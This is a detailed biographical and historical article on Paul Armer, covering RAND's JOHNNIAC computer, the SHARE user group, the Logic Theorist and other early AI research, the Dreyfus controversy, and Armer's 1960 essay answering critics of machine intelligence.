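# Paul Armer, RAND computing pioneer and early commentator on machine intelligence

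## Who was Paul Armer, and what did he build at RAND?

Paul Armer (1924–2016) was an American computing manager who spent twenty-one years at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that worked mainly for the US Air Force. He ran its computing department for about ten of those years. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon used the department's computer to run the Logic Theorist, which many historians call the first artificial intelligence program. Armer defended such research in a 1960 essay. He also helped IBM's customers organise to share programs, and in the 1970s he warned about what electronic payment would do to privacy.

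Armer came from Montebello, California. He served as an officer in the US Army Air Corps in Europe during the Second World War and earned a degree in meteorology from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1946. He joined RAND in 1947 and left in 1968 to direct the Stanford Computation Center. He moved to a Harvard programme on technology and society in 1970 and returned to Stanford to lecture in 1972. In 1978 he became the founding executive of the Charles Babbage Institute, an archive for the history of computing. These dates come from *Guide to the Paul Armer papers* (Wang and Gulbronson, 2016), the Computer History Museum's finding aid to the papers he and his family donated. They are consistent with his Stanford News obituary, *Paul Armer, former director of Stanford Computation Center, dies at 91*, which dates his death to 6 January 2016.

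Other reference pages disagree with the obituary on dates. IT History Society's *Paul Armer* says he died in 1995, which cannot be right, since he was listed for a museum talk in September 1998. Computer History Museum's *Paul Armer* places him at RAND until 1970, at the Stanford centre until 1978, and at the Babbage Institute from 1981. The obituary deserves more trust because it draws on his daughter and on Edward Feigenbaum, who ran the Stanford centre just before him.

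### From desk calculators to stored programs

RAND began in December 1945 as Project RAND, a study group for the Army Air Forces inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, and became an independent nonprofit corporation in May 1948. Its computing group, the numerical analysis department, was at first part of the mathematics division under John Williams. Willis Ware, the engineer who eventually took over the department from Armer, wrote its history. In *RAND and the Information Evolution*, Ware (2008) says the department did computing for the rest of RAND while also doing research on computing itself.

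In the late 1940s, staff laid out calculations on large worksheets and worked through them with mechanical desk calculators. For bigger jobs they used punched-card machines, each of which did a limited operation on a deck of cards, such as sorting it or adding up a column. The wiring on a removable board set the order of steps inside each machine. A "procedure writer" split the problem into passes and planned the wiring, and operators carried the cards from one machine to the next.

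Armer started at RAND in a junior position. UCLA's job bureau sent him there, and the mathematician Cecil Hastings interviewed him. He worked on a desk calculator before learning the card machines. On the evening shift, he found that once the boards were wired, there was little to do except move cards. Hastings, meanwhile, was working more than eighty hours a week and writing every procedure himself, so Armer offered to write some. A few weeks later he was on the day shift, dealing directly with the people who brought in the problems. A staff chart from January 1950 shows him heading the hand-computing group, a group of six in a department of 36 led by George Brown, a statistician from Princeton.

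By then RAND wanted more computing than cards could supply. It wanted a stored-program computer, which holds its instructions in the same memory as its numbers and so can be set up for a new problem without rewiring. In 1949 Williams, Brown and an engineer named Bill Gunning toured the country looking for someone to sell them one, but found no convincing supplier. Williams called it "a dismal scene", and the three recommended that RAND build its own.

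### JOHNNIAC

The only encouraging stop on the tour was the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where the mathematician John von Neumann was building a computer. RAND copied the design, as several other institutions did; INFORMS's *The JOHNNIAC in 1955* counts six machines in the "Princeton class". RAND named its copy JOHNNIAC, after von Neumann's first name. In October 1950 its backers estimated that it would take two years and $150,000 to build. By 1958 it had a new memory, a magnetic drum and a printer, and a RAND engineer valued it at $1.2 million.

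JOHNNIAC weighed two and a half tons and contained 5,000 vacuum tubes, according to the Computer History Museum's *JOHNNIAC*. It worked on "words" of 40 binary digits, and each word could hold two instructions. It used punched cards for input and output, while other machines of the day used teletypewriters. This suited a department full of card equipment and people who knew how to use it.

The memory was the hard part. Most builders of Princeton-type machines settled for the Williams tube (no relation to John Williams), a cathode-ray tube that stored each binary digit as a charged spot on its face. To read a digit, the circuits steered an electron beam to the right spot with a continuously varying voltage, and small disturbances caused errors. Gunning, who had worked on a Williams-tube memory at UCLA three days a week, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Bill Gunning*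 (2007) that flicking a light switch in the room with an IBM 701, which used such tubes, would probably produce an error. RAND instead chose the Selectron, a Radio Corporation of America (RCA) tube that used on-off signals to select the storage cell. Forty Selectrons, one for each digit of a word, held 256 words, according to the museum's *Johnniac Selectron Tube*.

RAND took a gamble on the Selectron tube, which its own maker, RCA, was dropping. In a June 1953 memo excerpted in Gruenberger's *History of the JOHNNIAC*, John Williams complained that RCA had become interested in television and never put in the time to debug the tube. The tubes cost $800 apiece by Ware's account, or $400 to $500 by Gunning's, and some turned noisy in service. The engineers had learned from RCA that a 1,000-volt spark to the glass would sometimes fix a noisy tube. No other working computer ever used the Selectron.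 Early in 1955 RAND replaced the tubes with a magnetic-core memory of 4,096 words, which had sixteen times the capacity. Ware writes that it was the first core memory produced commercially.

RAND intended the machine for daily work, and the designers set out to make it at least ten times as reliable as the Princeton original. Much of this depended on protecting the vacuum tubes. The engineers ran them below their rated load. A motor-driven transformer raised and lowered the heater voltage slowly, because a sudden change made the hot wire expand and scrape inside its sleeve. Meters on the end of the cabinet showed electrical leakage for a dozen tubes at a time, so staff could remove a weakening tube before it failed. Chilled air circulated inside the sealed frame, and it was cold enough that anyone who opened a door to make repairs soon wanted a ski jacket.

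JOHNNIAC produced errors when the night operator switched off the room lights, a fault that took a while to find. Gunning had routed signals through small neon lamps, and the voltage at which a neon lamp fires depends on how much light falls on it. He recalled fixing the problem by moving the lamps to another part of the circuit, while Ware recalled that a row of fluorescent lights was installed inside the doors. The fix worked, and in early 1956 the machine was consistently more reliable than the commercial IBM 701.

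The sources disagree on when JOHNNIAC started. Ware gives the first half of 1953 in one chapter and 1955 in another, and the museum's exhibit page gives 1954. It ran until February 1966 and logged 51,349 hours. In the early years it did production work for RAND's analysts. In 1955, for instance, William Orchard-Hays and Leola Cutler wrote a package for it that solved linear programming problems, which involve finding the best allocation of limited resources. From the late 1950s rented IBM machines did most of the work, and JOHNNIAC's time became nearly free for research.

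### What Armer had to do with it, and when he took charge

Others proposed, designed and engineered JOHNNIAC, so Wang and Gulbronson give Armer too much credit when they write that RAND built it under his leadership, as does Stanford News when it credits the machine to the department he headed. Brown, Williams and Gunning proposed the machine, and Gunning was chief engineer. After Gunning broke a leg skiing, Brown saw how much the project depended on one man, and in about 1952 he interviewed Ware, who joined to strengthen the team. Ware had worked on the Princeton computer before moving to a California aircraft company. The programme for the Computer Museum History Center's talk *Building Computers in 1953* (1998) lists Ware as designer, Gunning as project engineer and Armer as department head. During construction, Armer took part in the lectures and seminars that prepared RAND's card-machine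 people to program a computer, starting from binary numbers.

Sources disagree on when Armer became head of the department. Ware states that Armer succeeded Brown in 1951, and a few pages later that he led the department from its inception, which the 1950 chart contradicts. IT History Society has him in charge by 1952, while The RCA Selectron's page *The people of the RAND Corporation* lists Brown as head until 1957. Armer's tenure ended between 1 May 1962, when a chart shows him as head and Ware as his associate, and March 1964, by which time the two had swapped positions and the group had become the computer sciences department. Armer had tired of administration and arranged the swap himself. If he led the department for ten years, as the obituary states, he started between 1952 and 1954. Brown may well have continued to oversee the computer project after handing over the daily running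 of the department, which would explain some of the disagreement.

As head, Armer hired staff and bought computers. Mort Bernstein, who became one of JOHNNIAC's main programmers, decided on RAND after a two-hour interview with him in 1954. Armer had a rule never to take the first unit of a new model, because he thought early machines carried the maker's mistakes, and RAND's IBM 701 was number 11. He also helped organise contests in which programmers all got the same problem, to learn what background made a good one. He found that the winners were those who already had a reputation for being good, whatever their training.

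His department's most admired product in those years was the JOHNNIAC Open-Shop System, or JOSS. In a "closed shop", a scientist explained a problem to a professional programmer and waited. Shaw wanted scientists to solve small numerical problems themselves, at typewriters in their own offices, and in November 1960 he proposed to the department's management that the JOHNNIAC computer be used only for this. Armer headed the department at the time, and the IT History Society credits him with encouraging the project. Shaw designed JOSS and wrote the whole program, and two engineers, Tom Ellis and Mal Davis, built the link to the typewriters.

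JOSS served up to ten consoles at once by time-sharing. The computer worked on one person's problem, copied it to the magnetic drum, and read in the next person's. Each exchange took about half a second. Users typed commands in a small language of English verbs and ordinary algebra, and the machine gave results in decimal numbers. A few people tried a limited version in 1963, and RAND's staff used the full one daily from January 1964. Shaw later kept a list on his office door of other systems he believed JOSS had influenced. Ware puts the number at about a dozen.

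### SHARE

Armer (1956) described the project for which he could claim more personal credit in a conference paper, *SHARE*, which he subtitled a eulogy to cooperative effort. He began with the chances to cooperate that computer users had missed in the early 1950s. In 1950 IBM brought out the Card-Programmed Calculator, which arrived as a kit, and each customer had to design and wire the boards to make it a working calculator. IBM gathered the first buyers in one room before delivery, but none of them thought of doing the job together. Each was convinced, in Armer's phrase, that "I can do it better", and they went home and built incompatible machines.

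The same habit became expensive with the IBM 701. A new computer came with little software, and an installation (a computer and the people who ran it) usually spent more than a year's rent for the computer on writing its own basic programs. Routines written elsewhere were almost useless because they followed other conventions. RAND used at least four assemblers, the programs that turn symbolic instructions into the numerical code a machine runs, on its own 701. Writing and checking a program could cost as much as $10 an instruction. Some installations tried interpretive systems, which translate each instruction as the program runs. These made programming easier but slowed the computer by a factor of 10 to 100.

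In the autumn of 1954 Jack Strong and Frank Wagner of North American Aviation, an aircraft maker, suggested that the Los Angeles users write one good system together. This led to PACT, the Project for the Advancement of Coding Techniques, which produced a compiler for the 701. A compiler translates a program once, before it runs, with little loss of speed. Ware names Armer first among the four people central to RAND's part in the project. The committee members spent their first weeks getting over the belief that "our way is best" and learning what each other's words meant. Armer thought the habit of working together mattered as much as the compiler.

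SHARE grew out of this. In the summer of 1955 RAND, Lockheed and North American were all preparing for the 701's successor, the IBM 704, and began to discuss common standards. They described their plan at a seminar IBM held for western customers in Los Angeles early in August. Two weeks later, in the week of 22 August, RAND hosted the first meeting, with almost all of the 18 installations then considering a 704. It came only just in time, because four installations already had their own systems well advanced. The meeting adopted the assembler from one of these, the United Aircraft Corporation, as its standard, with changes. Another abandoned its own work to join, and the remaining two were too far along to switch.

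At the meeting, members also agreed on common instruction names, a card format and a way of distributing programs, and volunteers took on 37 programming jobs. When members met again in Philadelphia about three weeks later, 35 of the jobs had come in on time, along with more than twenty extra programs. Members didn't have to follow the standards at their own installations, but SHARE distributed only programs that did. In its rules, SHARE asked majorities to persuade dissenters rather than simply outvote them. By 31 October 1956 it had 62 member installations, some in Canada, France and England, with 76 machines on order and about three hundred programs in the library, including five for computing square roots, a convenient exercise for trainees.

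Armer estimated the benefit in dollars, using the United Aircraft assembler as his example. The usual estimate for finished code was $2 to $10 an instruction. He used the top figure because the assembler was elaborate, and concluded that an "isolationist" would pay about $25,000 to write a similar one, which implies some 2,500 instructions. Multiplying $25,000 by 62 members gives $1.55 million, and Armer put the saving on the order of $1.5 million.

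This estimate is very rough. At $2 an instruction, the same calculation gives $310,000. Armer admitted that not every member used the assembler, yet his total assumes that almost all did. It also assumes that each newcomer would otherwise have written something just as elaborate, when many would surely have made do with less. His larger estimate, about $50 million saved on all programming, is weaker still because it applies a rule of thumb, that basic software costs as much as the first year's rent, to machines that were mostly still on order. Armer was also openly enthusiastic and hoped his business audience would copy the idea. The counts of members and programs are better evidence than the dollar estimates, as is his observation that firms moving straight from desk calculators to a 704 told SHARE they could not have managed the move without it.

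It is hard to tell how much of this Armer did himself. He credited PACT to Strong and Wagner and SHARE to three companies, and claimed nothing for himself. RAND was one of the three, and it hosted SHARE's first meeting while he was probably running its computing.

### The professional societies

Armer was also active in the societies forming around the new field. By 1959 he represented the Association for Computing Machinery on the National Joint Computer Committee, which ran the two big American computer conferences each year. That year the committee sent eight people, including Armer and Ware, to the Soviet Union for two weeks to look at computers, and RAND published the delegation's report. In the early 1960s the department held a yearly private symposium where leading figures from the industry could speak freely. Ware thinks the idea came out of conversations between Armer and his colleague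 Fred Gruenberger, who did most of the work.

The American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) later replaced the joint committee and took over its conferences. Ware was its founding president. The IT History Society also lists Armer as a president but gives no years for his term, which must have come after Ware's.

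## What part did Armer play in the first artificial intelligence research?

Armer's department employed Cliff Shaw, one of the three people who wrote the early artificial intelligence programs, and ran the computer they used. Armer wrote none of the programs himself. In the 1960s he advertised a course in the new methods and hired the philosopher who became the field's best-known critic. It is hard to say how much he personally contributed to the programs, because the main accounts of the work hardly mention him.

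### How Newell, Shaw and Simon came together

Allen Newell arrived at RAND after a year of graduate study at Princeton. In *An Interview with Allen Newell* (Norberg, 1991), he recalled that on his first day John Williams, the head of the mathematics division, told him that he had bought all of Newell's time for the year and was now giving it back, so Newell should go and do something interesting.

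Newell chose to study how small groups behave. He gave four people a task to solve by passing messages, but his subjects included the logician Stephen Kleene and the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who worked out the answer in their heads and then acted on it. To see ordinary behaviour, he needed a situation too complex to solve that way. He joined a group of psychologists building a mock air-defence centre, where crews of 20 to 30 people worked eight hours a day for up to a month. His job was to produce what the crews saw on their radar screens.

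This took Newell down to the computing department, where he found Shaw, "this non-talking character". According to the encyclopedia entry *Newell, Allen*, the two programmed an IBM Card-Programmed Calculator to generate the radar pictures one after another from real flight data. Newell said he never did any numerical computing in his life, starting with this job. The job came before RAND had its IBM 701, so it may also have come before Armer took over the department.

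Herbert Simon studied organisations at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. According to INFORMS's *Brief Biography*, he became a RAND consultant through his work in operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations should make decisions. He came to talk to the air-defence group, was fascinated, and began working with Newell.

In mid-November 1954 Oliver Selfridge, a visiting researcher, gave four people at RAND an afternoon seminar on a small computer that he and his colleagues had programmed to recognise patterns. Newell called it a conversion experience, because he saw how a computer could handle any kind of symbol and adapt. He walked straight to Shaw's office and repeated the whole lecture. According to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*, Newell moved to Pittsburgh the next year to work with Simon but stayed on RAND's staff, and joined the Carnegie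 faculty only in 1961. Shaw stayed in Santa Monica, so he was the only one of the three who worked for Armer.

Shaw's interest in artificial intelligence was practical. He told Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed many of the field's founders for her history *Machines Who Think* (1979), that he saw it as a way to get past the limits of operations research and the neatly specified problems that computers could then handle.

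### The Logic Theorist

The three men completed the Logic Theorist in 1956. They designed it to prove theorems from the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The chapter deals with statements such as "if p, then p or q". It starts from five axioms and rules for deriving new theorems from old ones.

The Logic Theorist searched for proofs by working backwards. It began with the theorem to be proved and looked for something already known from which that theorem would follow. The alternative, which Newell, Shaw and Simon called the British Museum algorithm, was to write out everything that follows from the axioms until the right theorem turned up. That is hopeless in practice because the number of consequences grows so fast.

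The Logic Theorist tried substitution first. Theorem 2.01 is (p → ¬p) → ¬p, where "→" means "implies" and "¬" means "not". In words, a statement that implies its own negation is false. One of the axioms is (A ∨ A) → A, where "∨" means "or". Putting ¬p in place of A gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. *Principia* defines "A → B" as "¬A ∨ B", so ¬p ∨ ¬p can be written as p → ¬p, which gives the theorem.

When substitution failed, the program looked for an easier problem whose solution would settle the original one. Theorem 2.45, ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p, is an example. An earlier theorem in the chapter reads (A → B) → (¬B → ¬A). With p for A and p ∨ q for B, its right-hand side becomes 2.45, so proving the left-hand side, p → (p ∨ q), is enough. That is itself an earlier theorem. This method was called detachment. The program also used chaining for goals of the form A → C. It found a known theorem A → B and then tried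 to prove B → C.

Every goal can lead to several smaller ones, and each of those to more, so even a backward search soon becomes unmanageably large. The program used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to limit the search. One of these, the similarity test, compared the goal with each stored theorem on simple features, such as the number of different variables, so that the program worked only on theorems that resembled the goal. The test could reject a theorem that a proof needed, so the program was not guaranteed to find a proof even when a short one existed.

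Given the axioms and earlier theorems, the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's. The theorems are elementary, and a clerk could check any of them mechanically with a truth table, but people were excited that a machine had found proofs by selective search, somewhat as a student would. Newell remembered receiving many admiring letters, mostly from strangers.

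### List processing, and why JOHNNIAC mattered

Programmers usually reserved a fixed block of memory for each kind of data. This was awkward for the Logic Theorist because nobody could tell in advance how many subproblems it would create or how long its formulas would be. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a series of Information Processing Languages (IPLs) to avoid this problem. In an IPL, the programmer stores data as a linked list. Each item holds a symbol and the memory address of the next item, so the items can be anywhere in memory. To insert something in the middle of a list, the program changes one address and leaves everything else where it is. A list can also contain other lists, which suits formulas that have smaller formulas inside them.

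Ware calls the Information Processing Languages the first list-processing languages. Newell recalled that when John McCarthy, another founder of the field, talked one afternoon at IBM about the need for new languages, Newell already had one, written for a chess program. Newell and Tonge's *An Introduction to Information Processing Language V* explains that by 1960 the fifth version ran on the IBM 650, 704 and 709. Other laboratories could therefore use it without a JOHNNIAC.

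At first, the work depended on RAND's computer, JOHNNIAC. Carnegie's computing centre in the late 1950s consisted of one IBM 650 in a basement, and Newell said that the group did all its computing at RAND. He had a Teletype, a typewriter connected to a telegraph line, in his Pittsburgh apartment, and he and Shaw used it eight hours a day to design and correct runs. RAND paid the line's $800 monthly cost. By then JOHNNIAC had plenty of hours to spare for such work.

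### What Armer contributed

Armer's clearest contribution was staff and machine time. Shaw spent years working on programs that proved theorems and played chess, using a computer that Armer's department ran. Armer could presumably have given Shaw other work if he had thought the project foolish. He evidently didn't reassign him, but no surviving account describes Armer deciding to back the project, or a time when it needed rescuing.

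The funding is harder to trace to Armer. When Norberg asked who paid for the Teletype line, Newell answered "Rand" and explained that RAND was rich. RAND also paid Newell's salary for several years in Pittsburgh, and Simon had a Carnegie Foundation grant that Newell remembered as $40,000. Newell associated his freedom to do odd things with Williams and with RAND in general, and he had that freedom before he met Shaw.

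There is no good evidence that Armer protected the work from sceptics in the 1950s. Ware worked alongside him for some sixteen years but doesn't mention him in his pages on artificial intelligence. This omission means less than it might, because Ware took those pages from a 1986 survey by other RAND researchers, who were listing programs and publications and had little reason to discuss managers. McCorduck's book doesn't help much either, because she was close to the Carnegie computer scientists and tends to tell the story from Simon's side. Most likely, Armer did more than permit the work. He let good people get on with it and gave them what they needed, even though his department had bills to pay.

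Six of the 20 chapters in the first published book on artificial intelligence had already appeared as RAND reports, according to Ware. RAND's computer and its connection to Carnegie drew graduate students to Santa Monica, including Fred Tonge and Edward Feigenbaum, Armer's predecessor at Stanford.

### The summer institutes

RAND also taught the methods to outsiders. In the summer of 1958 the US Social Science Research Council held a three-week institute there on using computers to simulate human thinking. The council's *Simulation of Cognitive Processes* credits RAND with rooms, the use of JOHNNIAC, and the time of Newell, Shaw and Fred Gruenberger, a colleague of Armer's. The Ford Foundation paid for the committee behind the institute. According to the council's *Simulating Cognition*, Simon and Newell directed the course, with a staff that included Marvin Minsky of MIT and the psychologist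 George Miller. Twenty people attended and learned to program in the fourth version of IPL. This is the best-documented case of Armer's department lending its people and computer to the new field while he was in charge.

Four years later, Armer put his name to a similar course. In a 1962 notice in the trade magazine Computers and Automation, he invited applications for a Summer Research Training Institute in Heuristic Programming, to run at RAND from 18 June to 27 July. It would last six weeks, twice as long as the earlier course. He wanted academics, normally with a doctorate, but would consider exceptional doctoral candidates. Applicants already had to know how to program, and had until 30 March to apply. Participants would receive a stipend and travel money.

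The subject was how to program computers to solve complex problems "using some of the methods observed in human problem-solving", which is a fair description of the Logic Theorist. Armer gave no syllabus and named no lecturers, so what the participants learned is uncertain. He did tell applicants to write to Bert Green, a psychologist then at RAND. Green had used an IPL to build BASEBALL, an early program that answered questions asked in English, so he at least knew the tools. Applicants also needed programming experience, which suggests that Armer meant to train people who would go home and write programs, rather than give them a survey.

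### Hubert Dreyfus and *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*

In 1965, after handing the department over to Ware, Armer hired Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, to spend the summer at RAND. Armer thought Dreyfus was an impartial outsider. He later said he hadn't known that Dreyfus had already published a short attack on a talk Simon gave in 1961.

Brey (2001) describes the hiring differently. In this version, Dreyfus's students at MIT told him that computers had made his philosophy obsolete. He began to discuss computers with his brother Stuart, who worked at RAND, and through Stuart RAND recruited him to evaluate its new artificial intelligence program under Newell and Simon. Both accounts could be true if Stuart made the introduction and Armer agreed to it. But Brey's description of the program is inaccurate, because by 1965 the work was about ten years old and Newell had left RAND's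 staff. Dreyfus said little about the hiring in his later book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In the acknowledgements he thanked RAND for support and his brother for criticism, but did not mention Armer.

Dreyfus (1965) attacked the whole approach in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that people rely on three abilities that a digital computer cannot have, because it works step by step on separate facts. The first is fringe consciousness, the vague background awareness that lets a chess player notice a promising area of the board without checking every move. The second is telling what is essential in a problem from what is incidental, and the third is tolerating ambiguity, as when people understand a loose remark from its context. He sorted intelligent activities into four kinds and held that only two could do without these abilities: rote association, and simple formal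 problems that a machine can work through completely. The other two, complex games such as chess and open-ended matters such as ordinary language, would need a different sort of computer, for which the only model was the human brain. If he was right, heuristics like those in the Logic Theorist could never grow into general intelligence, however clever they became. He therefore compared artificial intelligence researchers to alchemists, who took some early successes as proof that they would one day make gold.

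Armer was taken aback by Dreyfus's paper and delayed its publication. He eventually allowed it, reasoning that an unwelcome conclusion was "no reason not to publish it". RAND issued it as one of its less formal papers, and it sold very well. The delay can't have been long if the usual dates are right, because the paper is dated December 1965, only months after the summer when Dreyfus wrote it.

Armer gave this explanation of his motives to McCorduck for her book, probably about a decade after the event. It shows him in a good light, but it is plausible. He had strong reasons to suppress the paper, since he believed in the research and his former department had housed it, yet RAND published it. It is less clear whether the decision was his alone, because he no longer headed the department.

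Simon was furious, and he most resented seeing RAND's name on what he called "garbage". Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, wrote a long reply in January 1968, which survives as Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Colleagues had told Papert not to bother. Some said that Dreyfus had a point even if his arguments were poor, since machine translation from Russian was in trouble. Others said he should read the paper as a kind of literature, a humanist's defence of the subtlety of human thought.

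Papert found "technical nonsense" in every paragraph Dreyfus wrote on the subject, and "nothing but muddle" in his explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess. He sympathised with people who feared what technology might do to society and to their self-image, but he thought it mattered whether the arguments were sound. He had also arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program, Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost. This embarrassed him but settled little, because he maintained that he had never said a computer could not learn to play. The two men stayed on speaking terms, and in 1972 Dreyfus listed Papert among the readers who had delayed his book and made it harder to dismiss.

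## What did Armer argue about intelligent machines?

Armer wrote the essay "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines" for people who thought such machines impossible or the research foolish. He wanted them to tolerate the research and, if possible, support it, even if they remained doubtful. He sorted their objections into kinds and answered each kind. He did not poll anyone, so the essay does not show how many people held each view.

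RAND issued the essay as paper P-2114 on 30 September 1960. The trade magazine Datamation printed it over five pages in March 1963, and it also appeared that year in Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman's anthology *Computers and Thought*. The September 1960 and March 1963 dates come from a bibliography by Howard Campaigne, an analyst at the US National Security Agency, which the bookseller Ptak has reproduced. The 1963 text cites work from 1961 and 1962, so some of it was written after 1960.

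Mortimer Taube, a specialist in library indexing, attacked the field in his book *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* (1961), which came out between the two versions. He argued that computers only follow formal rules, while translating and learning depend on meaning, which no set of formal rules could capture.

Armer called people who believed that machines could behave intelligently "positivists" and those who did not "negativists". He admitted that he had been a negativist ten years earlier, when he was running RAND's hand-computing group. By 1960 he was a positivist, and so was John Williams of RAND's mathematics division, who wrote a paper called "Toward Intelligent Machines" three months after Armer's.

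### The continuum of thinking

Armer proposed that thinking is a continuum with many dimensions, and that people and machines each have a position on every one of them. On this view, "Can machines think?" needs more than a yes or no answer. He compared thinking with transport. An aeroplane is much faster than a person on foot and carries more, but it can't climb a ladder. Both move, even though an aeroplane doesn't work like a pair of legs.

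Armer distinguished two dimensions of thinking, speed and sophistication. Computers were already far ahead of people in speed and far behind in sophistication. He remarked that a machine that matched human sophistication would be close to "super-human", because it would keep its advantage in speed. If he was right, machines would go from inferior to superior overall once their sophistication caught up, without spending long at the human level.

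The continuum is useful because it replaces a quarrel about a word with a question that research can answer, which is how far machines can go and in which directions. But it assumes that thinking comes in degrees. Someone who believes that understanding is either present or absent will say that a machine could go far on both of Armer's dimensions and still understand nothing. Sophistication is also much harder to measure than speed, and much of the dispute is about what should count towards it.

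### Seven negative arguments

Armer named seven arguments that negativists used: invidious comparison, superexcellence, definition, stipulation, false attribution, false extrapolation and the obedient slave. All seven appeared in debates then and later, in the Soviet Union as well as the United States.

An invidious comparison points to something a machine does worse than a human being. Such comparisons were often accurate. According to a 1964 CIA report on Soviet artificial intelligence, members of the Soviet council on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) argued that engineers should study the brain because it was far more reliable and productive than any electronic device. If intelligence is a continuum, such a comparison only shows where machines stand today. That is a good answer to anyone who infers that machines have no intelligence, but it gives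 no reason to expect them to improve.

Superexcellence means demanding something that hardly anyone can do. One critic wanted a machine to prove Fermat's last theorem, which mathematicians had failed to prove for three centuries. This is a hopeless test of thinking because almost nobody who has ever lived would pass it, so the positivist wins the argument. The demand is more reasonable if the critic only wanted evidence that the research was producing something important.

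If someone defines thinking as something only people do, then machines cannot think by definition, whatever they can do. The positivist can accept that definition and still ask what machines will be able to do, which the definition does not predict. This reply works against a critic who offers only a definition, but some critics also give reasons for theirs. Kirtchik, in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, describes a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov in which 1,400 young mathematicians fill a stadium and pass zeros and ones to each other by fixed rules. After some hours they learn that they have translated a phrase from Portuguese into Russian. None of them knew what they were doing, and the organiser concludes that imitating thought is not thinking. The American philosopher John Searle made a very similar argument famous in 1980 as the "Chinese room".

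Dneprov gives a reason for separating correct output from understanding, so a complaint about definitions doesn't refute him. A positivist might answer that the stadium as a whole understood Portuguese, even though nobody in it did, but that is a substantial claim that the positivist would have to prove.

A stipulation adds a condition that a performance must meet before it counts as intelligent. The Soviet Academy of Sciences' artificial intelligence sections later applied one to Kaissa, a chess program from Moscow that became world computer champion. Kirtchik reports that they classed such programs as operations research because the programs did not choose moves as human players do. That condition makes sense for someone studying human thought, as Newell and Simon were, but is irrelevant to someone who wants to know what machines can do. So the right response is to ask the critic why the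 condition matters, and sometimes the critic will have a good answer.

One kind of false attribution is assigning researchers a claim they didn't make, as when a critic hears "this program solves problems" and attacks the claim that a computer is a brain. Another is giving credit to the wrong party. Germogen Pospelov, who led the campaign to establish artificial intelligence as a field in the Soviet Union, wrote in 1985 that a chess tournament with a computer was really a tournament between programmers. The same reasoning would credit a chess teacher with all her pupils' wins. Correcting a misattribution removes a bad objection, but it doesn't show how good the program is.

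Critics make a false extrapolation when they treat the limits of present machines as permanent. Armer expected engineers to fit circuitry on the scale of a human brain into a cubic foot and run it on very little power, so he had little patience with arguments based on the size of 1960 machines. He was right that such limits can disappear. But positivists were also extrapolating, from a few early programs to general intelligence, and the objection applies equally to them.

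The most familiar of the seven is the obedient slave argument, which holds that a computer does only what its programmer tells it to do and so can never be original. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, gave the best contemporary answer in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He described a program that played checkers by giving numerical weights to factors such as the pieces gained or lost and their mobility. It periodically stopped to review the record of past games, worked out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses, and played on with those. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had told it how to learn but had not told it how to beat him, and presumably could not have.

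Soviet scientists had the same argument in June 1962, at a Moscow conference of about a thousand specialists. According to the CIA report, the physiologist Pyotr Anokhin maintained that a machine could only solve problems people had set, using methods people had put into it. Viktor Glushkov, a Ukrainian specialist in cybernetics, and the engineer A. A. Feldbaum replied that some machines already set themselves smaller problems on the way to solving a large one. The Logic Theorist had done this since 1956. These examples refute the claim that a program cannot surprise or outdo its author. But some people who use the argument really mean that a machine cannot choose its own aims, and the examples do not refute that.

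### Raising the bar

Armer complained that whenever a machine became able to do something that had seemed to need intelligence, critics decided that it had never needed intelligence after all. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, finds the same shift in the wider culture. Westerners had long believed that reasoning separated people from animals and machines. As machines began to reason during the 1960s, many writers came to define the essence of humanity by emotions and feelings instead of intelligence.

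Armer was right that this can make negativism impossible to refute, but it isn't always an evasion. People once thought a machine would need something like general intelligence to play excellent chess. Programs then did it largely by searching huge numbers of positions, and could do nothing else. Someone who concludes that chess was a poor test has learned something from the result. In fairness to the researchers, though, critics should say in advance what would change their minds.

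### The Soviet comparison

Armer also appealed to national rivalry, using his May 1959 visit to Soviet computing centres with the American delegation to argue that the United States should do more research on intelligent machines. The delegation's report, *Soviet Computer Technology* (Ware, 1960), covers the itinerary, the computing centres, the training of specialists and the design of components. Ware and Holland (1963), in *Soviet Cybernetics Technology*, recommend it for its first-hand information on machines such as the BESM, the Ural, the Strela and the Kiev. They add that the visit heightened RAND's interest in Soviet computing. RAND set up a series of translations and analyses on the subject in late 1961 and released the first volume in June 1963.

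Armer's Soviet hosts refused to show him some of what he asked to see, and he conceded that no substantive results had impressed him. This leaves his argument rather thin, since the hosts may have refused either to hide their work or because they had none to show.

Feigenbaum had similar trouble when he went to Moscow for a conference in the summer of 1960. In *Soviet Cybernetics and Computer Sciences, 1960*, he recalls that the leading computer design institute turned away visitors who carried written invitations from its director. He did talk to L. I. Gutenmakher, who had written some flamboyant speculation about machines that would simulate the brain. Feigenbaum told him that Newell and Simon expected a computer to be chess champion within ten years, and Gutenmakher thought the estimate too conservative. Yet Gutenmakher's laboratory employed no psychologists or physiologists, did no experiments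 on human memory and had no game-playing programs. A few of his staff were working on a machine to prove geometry theorems, but he had not heard of the American one.

In Tbilisi, the capital of Soviet Georgia, the computing centre's staff asked Feigenbaum about the computer that ran the Newell, Shaw and Simon chess program. He described Armer's JOHNNIAC, and they were particularly impressed that he called it an old machine. They also asked what use a chess machine was and who had allowed anyone to build one. Feigenbaum came home believing that Soviet computer science was not far behind and would advance quickly if its researchers got priority in the use of computers.

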